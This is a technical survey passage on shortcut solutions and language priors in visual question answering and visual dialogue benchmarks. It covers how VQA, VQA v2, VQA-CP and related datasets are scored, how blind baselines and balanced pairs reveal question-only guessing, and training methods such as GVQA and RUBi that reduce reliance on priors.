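# Shortcut solutions in visual question answering and visual dialogue benchmarks

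## The tasks, their scores, and what counts as a shortcut

In visual question answering, an AI model receives an image and a question about it and must answer the question. In visual dialogue, the model takes part in, or interprets, a conversation of several turns about an image. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images, texts and correct answers with a rule for scoring. A good score is supposed to mean that the model combines vision and language. Since 2015, however, experiments have shown that models can get many items right without combining the two, by using the wording of the question, the labels that annotators gave to the objects, an object's identification number, or the list of answers on offer.

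A shortcut is a rule that gives correct answers on a benchmark without the ability its designers want to test. Whether a particular rule counts as a shortcut depends on the task and the scoring, so this section describes those first. All the examples use one small picture of a lawn with a ball and two dogs, one asleep and the other standing.

### Four tasks and how researchers score them

The simplest task is one question about one image. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected free-form questions about photographs and had ten people answer each one. For the lawn picture a question might be "What is the sleeping dog lying on?" A model's answer earns credit according to how many of the ten people gave the same answer:

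accuracy = min(n / 3, 1)

where n is the number of people who gave exactly that answer. Before comparing, the scoring program puts everything in lower case, turns number words into digits and strips out punctuation and articles, so "the grass" matches "grass" but "lawn" does not. In practice Agrawal and colleagues average the formula over every way of leaving out one of the ten people. That works out at 0.3 for an answer that one person gave, 0.6 for two people, 0.9 for three, and full credit from four upwards. If six people wrote "grass", three "lawn" and one "ground", the three answers earn 1, 0.9 and 0.3.

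The scoring rule is lenient because people disagree, but this also makes guessing easier. When the ten annotators split over a yes/no question, "yes" and "no" can both earn full marks. A survey of the field, *Visual Question Answering* (2016), reports that saying "yes" to every yes/no question scores 71%, rather than the hoped-for 50% or so. The gap comes partly from the formula and partly from the annotators, who said "yes" more often than "no". VQA also has a multiple-choice version with 18 options per question. Agrawal and colleagues took some of the wrong options from people who had answered without seeing the image, so that common sense alone would not single out the right one.

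*Visual Dialog* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2016) extended the task from a single question to a series of linked questions. Its dataset, VisDial, comes from live chats between two people. One sees the image, while the other sees only a one-line caption and asks ten questions to help imagine the scene. For an image of a lawn, the questioner might ask whether there are any dogs, then whether either of them is asleep, and then "What is the other one doing?", which makes no sense without the earlier turns. A model receives the image, the caption, the conversation so far, the new question and 100 candidate answers, which it must rank from best to worst. The candidates include the person's actual answer, answers to the 50 most similar questions in the dataset and the 30 most popular answers, with random ones to fill the list.

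Several scores summarise where a model ranks the true answer, and *Making History Matter* (2019) defines them. Recall@k is the percentage of questions for which the true answer is among the top k. Mean rank is its average position. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the position. The last two can order models differently. Suppose one model puts the true answer first on one question and 50th on another, while a rival puts it fifth both times. The rival has the better mean rank (5 against 25.5), but the first model has the better mean reciprocal rank (0.51 against 0.2). A later dispute over VisDial depended partly on which of these two scores was used.

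Another problem with looking for one true answer among 100 candidates is that several may be right. *History for Visual Dialog* (2020) gives the example of "Nope", "No", "None" and "Cannot be seen". *Response to "Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue"* (Das, Parikh and Batra, 2019) describes the remedy, in which four people judge every candidate and a candidate's relevance is the fraction who accept it. The new score, normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), adds up the relevance of the model's top K answers, where K is the number of candidates that at least one judge accepted. It gives less weight to lower-ranked answers and divides the total by what the best possible ordering would earn.

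In referring expression recognition, the model receives an image, a set of boxes around the objects and, instead of a question, a phrase such as "the sleeping dog". It has to choose the box that the phrase describes. Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018), in *Visual Referring Expression Recognition*, score this with precision@k, the fraction of test items for which the right box is among the model's top k choices. Suppose a picture of a lawn has three boxes, two of them labelled "dog". Random guessing would be right one third of the time at k = 1 and two thirds of the time at k = 2. A program that ignores the pixels and matches the word "dog" to the box labels would be right half the time at k = 1 and always right at k = 2. For this item, precision@2 therefore doesn't measure whether a model can tell one dog from the other, which is the part that requires the picture.

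The last task, reference resolution in dialogue, is to work out which object a whole conversation refers to. *GuessWhat?!* (de Vries, Pietquin and colleagues, 2016) introduced a dataset built from a game in which two players see the same picture. One, the oracle, knows which object is the target. The other asks questions, which the oracle answers with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and then picks an object from a list. Researchers train one model to play the oracle and another, the guesser, to read a finished dialogue and pick the object. The score for each model is its error rate or, equivalently, its accuracy.

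Suppose the target on the lawn is the standing dog. An oracle model can answer "Is it the ball?" from the target's category label alone, because the label is "dog". To answer "Is it the sleeping dog?", it needs the image. Similarly, a guesser with only the list of labels could identify the target after a "yes" to "Is it the ball?", but a "yes" to "Is it the sleeping dog?" would leave two dogs to choose between. This limitation matters in practice because the guesser models of de Vries and colleagues receive each object as a category label and a set of coordinates, with no close-up of the object.

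Kottur, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *SIMMC 2.0*, transfer the task to shopping. A customer and an assistant talk in a computer-rendered clothes or furniture shop with about 20 objects in view, and the customer asks, for instance, for something similar to the two middle jackets on the table. The model has to return the identification numbers of both jackets. The assistant also has metadata, meaning structured text about each object such as its type, colour and price. Since one remark can refer to several objects, the score combines precision (the share of returned objects that are right) with recall (the share of right objects that the model returned):

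F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If someone says "both dogs" and the model returns the two dogs and a ball, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Returning every object doesn't lower F1 much when the scene contains few objects.

### The solution the designers had in mind

The standard account of shortcuts comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their positions. At least three rules fit the training pictures: one based on shape, one on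 position, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A test set from the same source as the training set cannot reveal which rule the network learned. Geirhos and colleagues call the shape rule the intended solution, because it uses the features people had in mind and keeps working when the conditions change. A shortcut is a rule that works on the ordinary test set but fails when the conditions change.

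A shortcut works because of a dataset bias, a regularity in how people collected or annotated the data. In the benchmarks described above, the most familiar bias is a language prior, the tendency of a question's wording to predict its answer without the image.

The weak point in this account is the word "intended". Nothing in the star and moon pictures marks shape as the proper feature, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice depends on who is judging. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the intention part of the definition by requiring someone to specify first which features are relevant to the task. Any correlation between the answer and some other feature is then spurious, however strong it is, and a shortcut appears only when a model bases its decision on that correlation. The survey also separates world-induced correlations, which hold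 outside the dataset too (water birds do tend to be near water), from sampling-induced ones, which the collection process created.

*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examines how researchers use the term "spurious correlation" in practice. Of the 287 papers coded, only 12 relied on the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Researchers more often objected that a correlation would not carry over to new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), was harmful (80), or was one a human would not use (53). A paper could fall under several of these headings. The criteria can disagree, as they do in the banana example.

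### The banana, and other hard cases

Agrawal and colleagues noticed that models with no access to the image did surprisingly well on VQA. They gave the example of "What color is the banana?", to which "yellow" is usually the right answer.

Answering "yellow" when asked the color of a banana, without looking at the image, seems reasonable. The correlation comes from the world and holds in most kitchens, and people rely on it too. When Agrawal and colleagues tested people on VQA questions, those who answered without the image scored 40.81%, compared with 83.30% for those who saw it. The answer meets two of Bell and Wang's criteria because it carries over to new data and resembles what humans do.

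Agrawal and colleagues told their question writers to ask only questions that require the image, so a correct answer reached without it fails by the designers' own standard. It is more useful to ask how a model answers when the banana is green. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a study of image classifiers, makes a distinction that transfers well to this case. Using context is not in itself a fault, since humans use it to become more confident, but it becomes harmful when the contextual feature is enough to trigger the decision with the object absent. Similarly, the word "banana" may raise the odds of "yellow" as long as the image can still change the answer, but a model that calls a green banana yellow is relying on its prior alone.

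Asking the colour of a yellow banana can't distinguish a model that examines the picture from one that always answers "yellow", since both can get it right. This is a flaw in the test, whichever kind of model is being tested. If 90 of the bananas in 100 such questions are yellow, always answering "yellow" scores 90%, while a model that examines each picture but misreads one colour in eight scores about 88%.

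Agrawal and colleagues also mention the colour of a fire hydrant, which is local knowledge, so whether it carries over to new data depends on what one counts as new data. Bell and Wang note that a correlation may hold in another city but not on another continent. Das and colleagues observe that people who can see the picture ask "Is there a clocktower in the picture?" only when there is one, so "yes" is a good answer to such questions. This pattern comes from letting the questioners see the picture, not from knowledge about clock towers. In VisDial, where questioners do not see the picture, "yes" makes up slightly less than half of the yes/no answers. The rule would not help a blind person who asks a phone the same question, and might harm them.

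The category label in "Is it the ball?" is the hardest of these to classify. It is relevant, a human would use it, and it carries over to any setting in which somebody supplies labels. But the annotator who wrote "ball" has already identified the object, so the model doesn't have to recognise it. Using labels is legitimate if the score is meant to measure how well a model follows a dialogue given those labels, but it is a shortcut if researchers report the score as visual understanding. Using an object's identification number is a shortcut in either case, since the number 8 has nothing to do with being a jacket.

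### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Two kinds of experiment recur in this literature. A blind baseline is a model tested, and often also trained, without the image. An input ablation removes or scrambles one input, such as the image, the earlier turns of the dialogue or the order of the words, to see how far the score falls. Researchers have drawn at least three conclusions from such experiments: that a model can solve the benchmark from a cue, that a given model does use the cue, and that the model lacks the intended ability. Each experiment on VQA, VisDial, GuessWhat?! and SIMMC supports at least one of these conclusions, but rarely all three.

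The easiest claim to establish is that a benchmark can be solved from a cue. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure, which is to cut every training and test example down to a chosen part of the input, train a new model from scratch on what is left, and test it. If the model scores well above chance, the benchmark can be solved to that extent without the rest of the input. A low score does not rule out a shortcut. The paper shows this with SNLI, a text-only dataset in which a model judges whether a second sentence follows from a first. In one variant, the first sentence is replaced with the correct label, so a model that reads only the second sentence can only score at chance, while a model that reads both can copy the answer. Low scores can also miss shortcuts in the real data. There, a model given only the second sentence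 reached 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence, which looks useless to a human, raised the score to 74.6%, and the model then solved 15% of the items that had looked "hard".

Showing that a particular model uses the cue requires an experiment on that model. In the lawn example, one could relabel the ball as "dog", leave the picture unchanged and see whether the answer to "Is it the ball?" changes. Cirik and colleagues retrained one system on referring expressions whose words had been shuffled, and its accuracy fell only from 70.5% to 67.5%. This shows that a model can do nearly as well on this dataset without word order. It does not show whether the original system used word order in intact phrases, so it does not establish their conclusion that such systems do not depend much on sentence structure.

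The claim that the model lacks the ability is the hardest to support. A model may answer "Is it the ball?" from the label, because the label is sufficient, and still use the image to answer "Is it the sleeping dog?" The evidence for this claim must include failures on items where the cue is missing or misleading.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, ran this kind of test on text. They took examples that a simple or partial-input model had got right and rewrote the context by hand so that the correct answer changed while the sentence carrying the cue stayed the same. A model that followed the cue would now be wrong nearly every time. The full-input model, trained on the original, biased data, was right on roughly three quarters of the 600 rewritten examples. Its accuracy was only 42% on those where the answer had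 changed from "neutral" to "follows", so the cue still had some influence. They conclude that a strong partial-input baseline suggests models might be ignoring the context but does not prove it.

Geirhos and colleagues adapt a maxim from animal psychology and advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. This is compatible with the position above, because the maxim only puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the ability. A score that a shortcut could explain doesn't show whether the model uses the image or ignores it. How often models with the full input take the shortcut has to be measured. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated the test over more tasks and datasets and found that the frequency varies by task and dataset.

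## Answers that the question gives away in VQA

The first VQA dataset had a strong language prior even though its designers took steps to prevent one. Agrawal and colleagues hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to write three questions about each of 204,721 photographs. The writers looked at the photograph and tried to "stump a smart robot" that could already recognise objects, scenes and colours. Pilot studies had also tested instructions to stump a toddler or an alien, but the robot version produced the most varied questions. Each question had to be one that people would need the photograph to answer, and it had to differ from any earlier questions about the same photograph, which the writers were shown.

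The answers varied much less than the questions. Of all the answers people gave, 22.8% were "yes" and 15.4% were "no". The next most common were "2", "1" and "white", which were much rarer. The thousand most common answers made up about 83% of the total, so Agrawal and colleagues could build a model that simply chose among them.

The opening words of a question narrow the likely answers further. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report that "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that begin "How many". Always answering "yes" to questions that begin "Do you see a" scores 87%, without reading the rest of the question or looking at the picture.

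The tennis figure mostly reflects which photographs are in the collection. The 87% and the clock-tower questions have the same cause. The question writers were looking at the picture and tended to ask about things in it. Goyal and colleagues call this visual priming bias and credit the observation to *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015), a study of yes/no questions about clipart scenes.

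Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that memorised the first four words of each training question and the most common answer to questions starting that way. It scored 75.11% on new questions, compared with 68.67% for always answering "yes". On the 61 questions starting "is there a fire", "yes" scored 97.21%. Priming can also favour "no". On the 22 questions starting "are there leaves on", "no" scored 98.18%, because people asked about leaves when the tree was bare and didn't ask in the many more scenes where trees were in full leaf.

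General knowledge is enough to guess "yellow" in the banana example, but in the leaves example it would probably lead someone to guess that the trees have leaves, which is wrong. Only a model trained on questions from the same source can learn to say "no". This may help to explain why a question-only model, the blind baseline for this task, scored 50.39% on VQA, while people answering without the image scored 40.81%. The people could use common sense, but they had not seen the hundreds of thousands of earlier questions and answers that the model was trained on.

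### Why equal numbers of "yes" and "no" do not help

A program can still guess answers from a question's wording after questions are added or removed to make "yes" and "no" equally common. This balancing evens out P(A), the frequency of each answer in the whole dataset, but the program can use P(A|Q), the frequency of each answer among questions with a given wording.

A test can have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers and still let a program guess most of them from the wording of the questions. Goyal and colleagues report that the answer is "yes" for 98% of questions starting "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those starting "Is the man standing". Suppose a test has 284 questions of the first type and 716 of the second. "Yes" is then right for 278 of the clock questions and 222 of the others, or 500 of the 1,000, so a program that always answers "yes" scores 50%. A program that answers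 "yes" to the clock questions and "no" to the others gets 278 + 494 = 772 right, or 77%, without seeing the images.

In general, a program that gives the commonest answer to each question type can expect to score

Σ P(t) × max P(a|t)

where the sum runs over the question types t, P(t) is the share of questions of that type, and max P(a|t) is the frequency of the commonest answer within it. (This ignores partial credit.) The overall frequency of "yes" does not appear in the formula. To bring the score down, the answers have to become more even within each type.

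By the same formula, a regularity adds more to total accuracy when its question type is more common. "What sport" questions make up 0.81% of VQA, so getting 41% of them right adds about a third of a percentage point to the total. "How many" questions make up 10.28%, and answering "2" to all of them adds about four points.

Agrawal and colleagues ran this program on the real dataset. Always answering "yes" scored 29.66%, and giving the most common answer to each question type scored 37.54%. The score on yes/no questions rose only from 70.81% to 71.03%. About half of the gain came from questions answered with a number, where the score rose from 0.39% to 35.77%, and most of the rest came from questions about colours, sports and the like.

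The question-only model, which takes the whole question as input, scored 50.39%. Adding the image to the same design raised the score to 57.75%, with gains of about two points on yes/no questions, two on number questions and 13 on all others.

The results of a simpler pair of models suggest why the gains were so uneven. Adding the image raised accuracy on "What sport" questions from 37.96% to 81.12%, but lowered it on "How many" questions from 43.78% to 40.33%. These models received a single summary of the whole photograph, which is enough to recognise a tennis court but not much use for counting zebras. So part of the reliance on the question probably came from weak vision, since a model that can't count does best by answering "2".

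### Whether trained models read the question and used the image

In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) studied how three models, among the best or most typical of their time, behave when given the image as well as the question. One used a single summary of the image. The other two used attention, which gives some regions of the image more weight than others, and one of these, MCB, had won the 2016 VQA Challenge. The three models scored 54.13%, 57.02% and 60.36% on the full task.

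In the first test, the models saw the image but received the question a few words at a time. Given half of the question, they already gave their final answer in 40%, 49% and 45% of cases. For "How many different directions are the benches facing?", one model answered "2" after the second word and never changed its answer, although the right answer was 3.

However, an early answer is not always a fault. For "What type of surface is the man standing on?", the model correctly gave its final answer, "grass", as soon as it reached "surface". A person looking at the photograph might not need the remaining words either. More than half of the answers also changed between the halfway point and the end of the question, so the models did use later words. They often reached their final answer early, but the test can't show whether they got it from the picture.

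The second test measured how often a model repeated its answer when the same question was paired with different images. It used the 263 questions that people had asked about at least 25 images each. The model without attention gave the same answer on at least half of the images for 56% of these questions, compared with 42% and 40% for the two attention models.

Again, a repeated answer may be correct. People asked "What covers the ground?" only when the ground was covered with snow, so a model that always answers "snow" makes no mistakes. On questions where the models gave the same answer for just over half of the images, all three were more accurate than they were overall. Interpreting the 56% requires knowing how often the correct answer itself repeats, and the paper doesn't give that figure. The comparison between models is more useful because all three were tested on the same questions.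 The attention models' answers varied more.

The paper also has a case like the green banana. The model without attention failed to answer "green" when asked about the colour of some safety cones, and the most similar training questions were all about orange cones. More generally, the models' accuracy fell as the right answer became less similar to the answers to similar training questions, with correlations of −0.62 for two models and −0.47 for MCB.

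Agrawal, Batra and Parikh point out that this behaviour is in a sense correct, because training rewards a model for matching the statistics of the dataset. They ask whether the field needs new kinds of model, or datasets with different biases. VQA v2, released the following year, was an attempt at such a dataset.

### How VQA v2 pairs its images

The idea behind VQA v2 is to ask the same question about two similar images that have different answers. Zhang and colleagues had already done this with clipart. Workers received a scene and a question such as "Is a cloud covering the sun?" and changed the scene as little as possible until the answer flipped, for instance by dragging the sun into open sky. Workers could not edit photographs this way, so Goyal and colleagues searched for a second photograph instead:

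1. They took a photograph, a question and its commonest answer from the first dataset.
2. A neural network trained to recognise objects converted every photograph into a list of numbers, and a program found the 24 photographs whose numbers were closest to those of the original.
3. A worker looked at the 24 photographs and picked one for which the question made sense but the answer was different. "What is the woman doing?" only makes sense if there is a woman in view.
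4. Ten other workers answered the question for the new photograph, and the commonest of their answers became the new answer.

The finished dataset keeps both photographs and has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, almost twice as many as before. The answers within each question type also became more evenly spread, as measured by the average entropy of their distribution, which rose by 56%.

For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable photograph among the 24. Sometimes the question was about a small object that the similar-looking photographs did not contain. In other cases the alternative was rare, as in Goyal and colleagues' example of a banana that is not yellow. The repair therefore tends to miss the questions with the strongest priors. The last step also failed in about 9% of cases, where the most common of the ten new answers was the same as before.

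### What pairing does to a model that cannot see

In a perfect pair, the question might be "Is the dog asleep?", with the dog asleep in one photograph and awake in the other. A question-only model receives the same input for both photographs, so it gives the same answer and is right at most once. On a dataset made only of perfect pairs, it could therefore score no higher than 50%, however much it had learned about the frequencies of answers.

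The cap for VQA v2 is higher. The validation set has about 214,000 items, of which 93,000 use one of the added photographs. Of the 121,000 original items, 93,000 are paired with an added one and 28,000 are not. At best, a question-only model could get all 28,000 unpaired items and one item from each pair right, for a total of 121,000, or 57%. If both items have the same answer in 9% of the pairs, it could get another 8,000 right and reach about 60%.

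The scoring rule raises the cap a little more, because "yes" and "no" can both earn full marks when the annotators disagree. A model can then get full credit on both halves of a pair without changing its answer. Zhang and colleagues saw this effect on their clipart scenes, about a fifth of which still had no usable partner after balancing. Always answering "no" scored 63.85% on the balanced test and a trained question-only model scored 63.33%, so a score well above 50% on yes/no questions can be no better than guessing.

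Counting a pair as correct only if both answers are right removes this problem. Zhang and colleagues did this only for pairs whose two majority answers were opposite, so the question-only model scored zero by construction. A model that also received a description of the whole scene scored 78.49% on the original clipart test, about the same as the question-only model's 78.90%, but it got both answers right on only 3.20% of the pairs. After training on a balanced set of similar size, the same design got both right on 23.13% of them. The design could therefore use the scene, but the original training data did little to train it to do so.

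The improvement was smaller with photographs. Goyal and colleagues tested HieCoAtt, a model with attention, on the pairs in VQA v2. When they trained it on the first dataset, it got both answers right on 13.5% of the pairs and gave the same answer for both photographs on 59.9%. Training on VQA v2 changed these figures to 17.7% and 49.4%.

Not all of the remaining failures can be attributed to the language prior. The program that selected the 24 candidates and the model under test both used features from the same kind of image network, so the photographs in each pair have similar features. If those features do not capture the difference between the two photographs, the model will give the same answer for both, even if it has no preference for any answer.

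### Results on the paired data

Goyal and colleagues report the accuracies below for the two versions of the dataset. The third row uses a VQA v2 training set cut to about the size of the first dataset, and the last row uses the full VQA v2 training set.

| Training and test data | Always "yes" | Question only | Question and image, no attention | HieCoAtt | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train v1, test v1 | 27.38 | 48.21 | 54.40 | 57.09 | 60.36 |
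| Train v1, test v2 | 24.04 | 41.40 | 47.56 | 50.31 | 54.22 |
| Train half of v2, test v2 | 24.04 | 41.47 | 49.23 | 51.88 | 56.08 |
| Train v2, test v2 | 24.04 | 43.01 | 51.62 | 54.57 | 59.14 |

MCB's accuracy fell by 6.14 points when it was tested on the second test set instead of the first without retraining. The drop was most visible on yes/no questions, where accuracy fell from 81.20% to 70.40%. Goyal and colleagues take this as confirmation that the models had been exploiting language priors. The question-only model lost 6.81 points, and harder photographs can't explain its drop because it never sees them. Weaker priors are therefore enough to explain a drop the size of MCB's, although the new photographs may also be harder for MCB to interpret.

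When each model was trained and tested on the same dataset, the question-only model scored 48.21% on the first dataset and 43.01% on the second, while MCB scored 60.36% and 59.14%. The question-only model's score was therefore 80% of MCB's on the first dataset and 73% on the second. MCB also benefited from the second dataset's larger training set, and with training sets of equal size the second figure is 74%.

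MCB differs from the question-only model in more than its access to the image. The model without attention is a fairer comparison because its architecture is similar to the question-only model's, with the image added. Against that model, the share of the score that the question-only model could reach fell from 89% to 83%. By either measure, the image mattered more in VQA v2 than before, but a model without the image could still get most of the score. Goyal and colleagues describe the bias as alleviated but not eliminated.

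The 73% does not mean that MCB guessed 73% of its correct answers, because the two models may be right about different questions, and MCB may have used the image on questions that the other model got right by luck. Biased data collection does not account for all of the 43.01% either. A program that always answers "yes" gets 24.04%. It also helps to know that "What color" calls for a colour, as any competent speaker of English does.

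Some of the score on VQA v2 still comes from priors that the revision did not remove. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, found that giving the most common answer to each question type scored 35.13% on the first dataset and 32.06% on VQA v2. The training and test questions in VQA v2 have similar answer frequencies, so a guess learned from the training questions also helps on the test questions. To address this, they rearranged the data so that the frequencies differ.

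### VQA v2 in the model reports of 2025 and 2026

These experiments, from 2015 to 2017, tested small networks trained specifically for VQA. Today's models learn from far larger collections of text and images, so the percentages above are weak evidence of how much any of them relies on the question. VQA v2 is still in use, but developers have begun to leave it out of their main comparisons.

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives VQA v2 scores for models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They scored 63.9%, 71.2% and 72.9% after general training, and 84.1%, 84.9% and 85.1% after further training for individual benchmarks. After the further training, the largest model scored only one point higher than the smallest, despite being almost seven times the size. All three also scored slightly above the 83.30% that people scored on the first version of VQA, which has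 a different test set.

The further training raised the smallest model's score by about 20 points. It may have improved the model's vision, but the model could also have learned which wording the scoring program accepts and which answers are common. Accuracy alone does not separate these effects. Giving a question-only model the same further training would show how much of the gain is possible without the image.

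The vision results in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) cover university-level problems, mathematics, medicine, infographics and document parsing, but don't include VQA v2. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) likewise list newer benchmarks under general visual question answering. *Molmo2* (2026) still includes VQA v2 among its 11 single-image benchmarks and reports a state-of-the-art score on it. However, the Molmo2 models trail other open-weight models on MathVista and MMMU, which test reasoning about images, so a lead on VQA v2 doesn't necessarily carry over to harder tasks.

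*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sampled 100 wrong answers on VQA v2 from each of two models and had GPT-4o sort them by type. GPT-4o attributed 20.4% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors to "prior bias", against 4.2% for SmolVLM2-500M, a much smaller and less accurate model. GPT-4o worked from text alone, without the photographs, so it could not check whether a wrong answer came from a language prior or from a misreading of the picture.

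## Tests that change the answer frequencies between training and test

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal and colleagues introduced VQA-CP ("changing priors"), which divides the existing VQA photographs, questions and answers differently between training and test, so that the common training answers for a given type of question are rare or missing in the test. A model that relies on the training frequencies should then do badly, while one that recognises what is in the photograph should do about as well as before.

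### How VQA-CP divides the data

Agrawal and colleagues made one version from the first VQA dataset and another, VQA-CP v2, from VQA v2. The procedure is the same for both:

1. They merged the training and validation questions and grouped them by question type and correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" share a group if both answers are "white". If the dog is black, its question goes into another group.
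2. A program goes through the groups and puts each one into the test set, unless it is already in the training set.
3. After each addition, the program lists the words in the test groups' question types and answers that the training set doesn't yet contain. It then finds the unassigned group that covers most of them and puts that group into the training set.
4. When the test set holds about a third of the data, all the remaining groups go into the training set.

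The third step ensures that few test questions are about things absent from training. In VQA-CP v2, about 99% of the content words in the test questions also occur in training questions, and the thousand most common training answers cover about 96% of the test answers.

Since each group stays whole, the change is more drastic than a shift in frequency. If the "What color is the" questions with the answer "red" are in the test set, "red" is never the agreed answer to a question of that type in training, although it may be for questions that begin differently. A program that gives the most common training answer for each question type should therefore score zero, but it scored 8.76% because annotators sometimes disagree and a minority answer earns partial credit.

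Agrawal and colleagues trained several models on each dataset and tested them on that dataset's own test questions:

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer per question type | 32.06 | 8.76 | 23.30 |
| Question only | 43.01 | 15.95 | 27.06 |
| Question and image, no attention | 51.61 | 19.73 | 31.88 |
| NMN | 51.62 | 27.47 | 24.15 |
| SAN | 52.02 | 24.96 | 27.06 |
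| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 | 23.38 |

SAN uses attention, and NMN assembles a network from small modules according to the structure of the question. SAN scored 0.4 points higher than NMN on VQA v2 but 2.5 points lower on VQA-CP v2. MCB ranked first on both, but its score was more than a third lower on VQA-CP v2.

### What a fall in the score can show

The yes/no questions give the clearest evidence that the models used the training frequencies. MCB's accuracy on them fell from 77.91% to 41.01%. Random guessing between yes and no would score at least 50%, so poor vision alone can't explain a score of 41%. Something must have biased the model towards the wrong answer, most likely the reversed frequencies.

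MCB's result on VQA-CP v2 does not measure how much the MCB trained on VQA v2 relied on the question, because a separate copy was trained for VQA-CP v2, on data that rewards the shortcut more strongly. The two halves of a VQA v2 pair have different answers and therefore belong to different groups, so one can be in the VQA-CP training set and the other in the test set. If nearly all the training questions of a certain type have the answer "no", a model can answer them without the image, and training does little to teach it to use the image.

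A more basic difficulty is that using answer frequencies is often the right thing to do. Suppose 90 of 100 training bananas are yellow and 10 are green, and a model's vision identifies the colour correctly 80% of the time. Of the bananas identified as green, 8 are green and 18 are yellow. The best policy is therefore always to answer "yellow", which scores 90%. On a test with 10 yellow bananas and 90 green ones, the same policy scores 10%.

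Now suppose the model's vision is right 95% of the time. Of the bananas that look green to it, 9.5 on average are green and 4.5 are yellow, so it does best by trusting the image. This model scores 95% on both tests, while the earlier one loses 80 points, even though both weigh the frequencies correctly and differ only in the accuracy of their vision. A fall on VQA-CP can therefore reflect weak vision as well as reliance on priors. In the table, the model that receives only a single summary of the image lost the most, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the others may have lost less because their visual processing is stronger.

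*Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) provides more direct evidence about the role of vision. Its benchmark, GQA-OOD, leaves the training data unchanged and measures accuracy separately on common and rare answers within narrow groups of questions, such as those about the colour of roses. An answer is rare if it occurs no more than 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. LXMERT, a model with extensive pre-training on images and text, scored 57.7% on common answers and 49.8% on rare ones. Another model, trained on the same skewed data, received the annotators' list of objects instead of the photograph, and its accuracy hardly changed as the answers became rarer. This result fits the banana calculation, but the comparison somewhat favours the model given the object list because a program had generated the questions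 from the same annotations.

### Separating what is in the image from what kind of answer to give

Agrawal and colleagues also designed GVQA, a model that cannot easily learn to associate a question's opening words with a particular answer. For "What color is the dog?", one part of GVQA receives the image and the question without "What color is the", so it can't learn that those words usually go with "white". It finds the relevant region of the image and predicts which of about 2,000 concepts are present, for example "black", "dog" and "furry". Another part receives the whole question but no image, and chooses one of 50 clusters of answers, in this case colours. A final part combines the two results and returns "black".

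GVQA handles yes/no questions differently. For "Is the person wearing shorts?", it extracts the word "shorts" and checks whether it has recognised that concept in the image.

GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 24.96% for SAN, whose attention mechanism it uses. Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 38.35% to 57.99%. On questions with answers other than yes, no or a number, which include the colour questions, accuracy rose only from 21.74% to 22.14%. In an experiment on VQA-CP v1, Agrawal and colleagues replaced the word-extraction step with an ordinary language network, and accuracy on yes/no questions fell by 28.76 points.

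GVQA did worse than SAN on ordinary VQA v2, scoring 48.24% against 52.02%. This is expected, because GVQA ignores answer frequencies that still hold there. Agrawal and colleagues propose that future models still fall back on knowledge such as the usual colour of the sky when they are unsure what the image shows. Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) make a similar distinction in *MUTANT*. They say a model needs to learn that "What sport" calls for the name of a sport, but should not learn that the sport is always tennis.

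### Training a model to rely less on the question

Other researchers changed how they trained the model rather than its design. A well-known example, *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019), adds a question-only branch during training that learns to guess the answer without the image. The branch's guesses control how much the main model learns from each example.

Let f(v, q) be the main model's scores for all possible answers, given image v and question q. The branch produces a mask m(q) with a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, which is higher for answers that the question makes likely. During training, RUBi multiplies the scores by the mask, answer by answer:

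f′(v, q) = f(v, q) × m(q)

The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, has two parts:

L = −log p′(a) − log p_q(a)

Here a is the correct answer, p′(a) is its probability under the masked scores, and p_q(a) is the probability that the branch gives it from the question alone. The first part trains the main model together with the network that makes the mask. The second part keeps the branch good at guessing, and Cadene and colleagues block it from changing the question encoder that the branch shares with the main model. After training, they discard the branch and use only f(v, q).

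In the banana example, the main model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.80 for a yellow banana. The mask raises this to 0.94, so the main loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06 and the model learns little from the example. For a green banana, the mask shifts probability towards the wrong answer, and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20, which strengthens the training signal to use the image.

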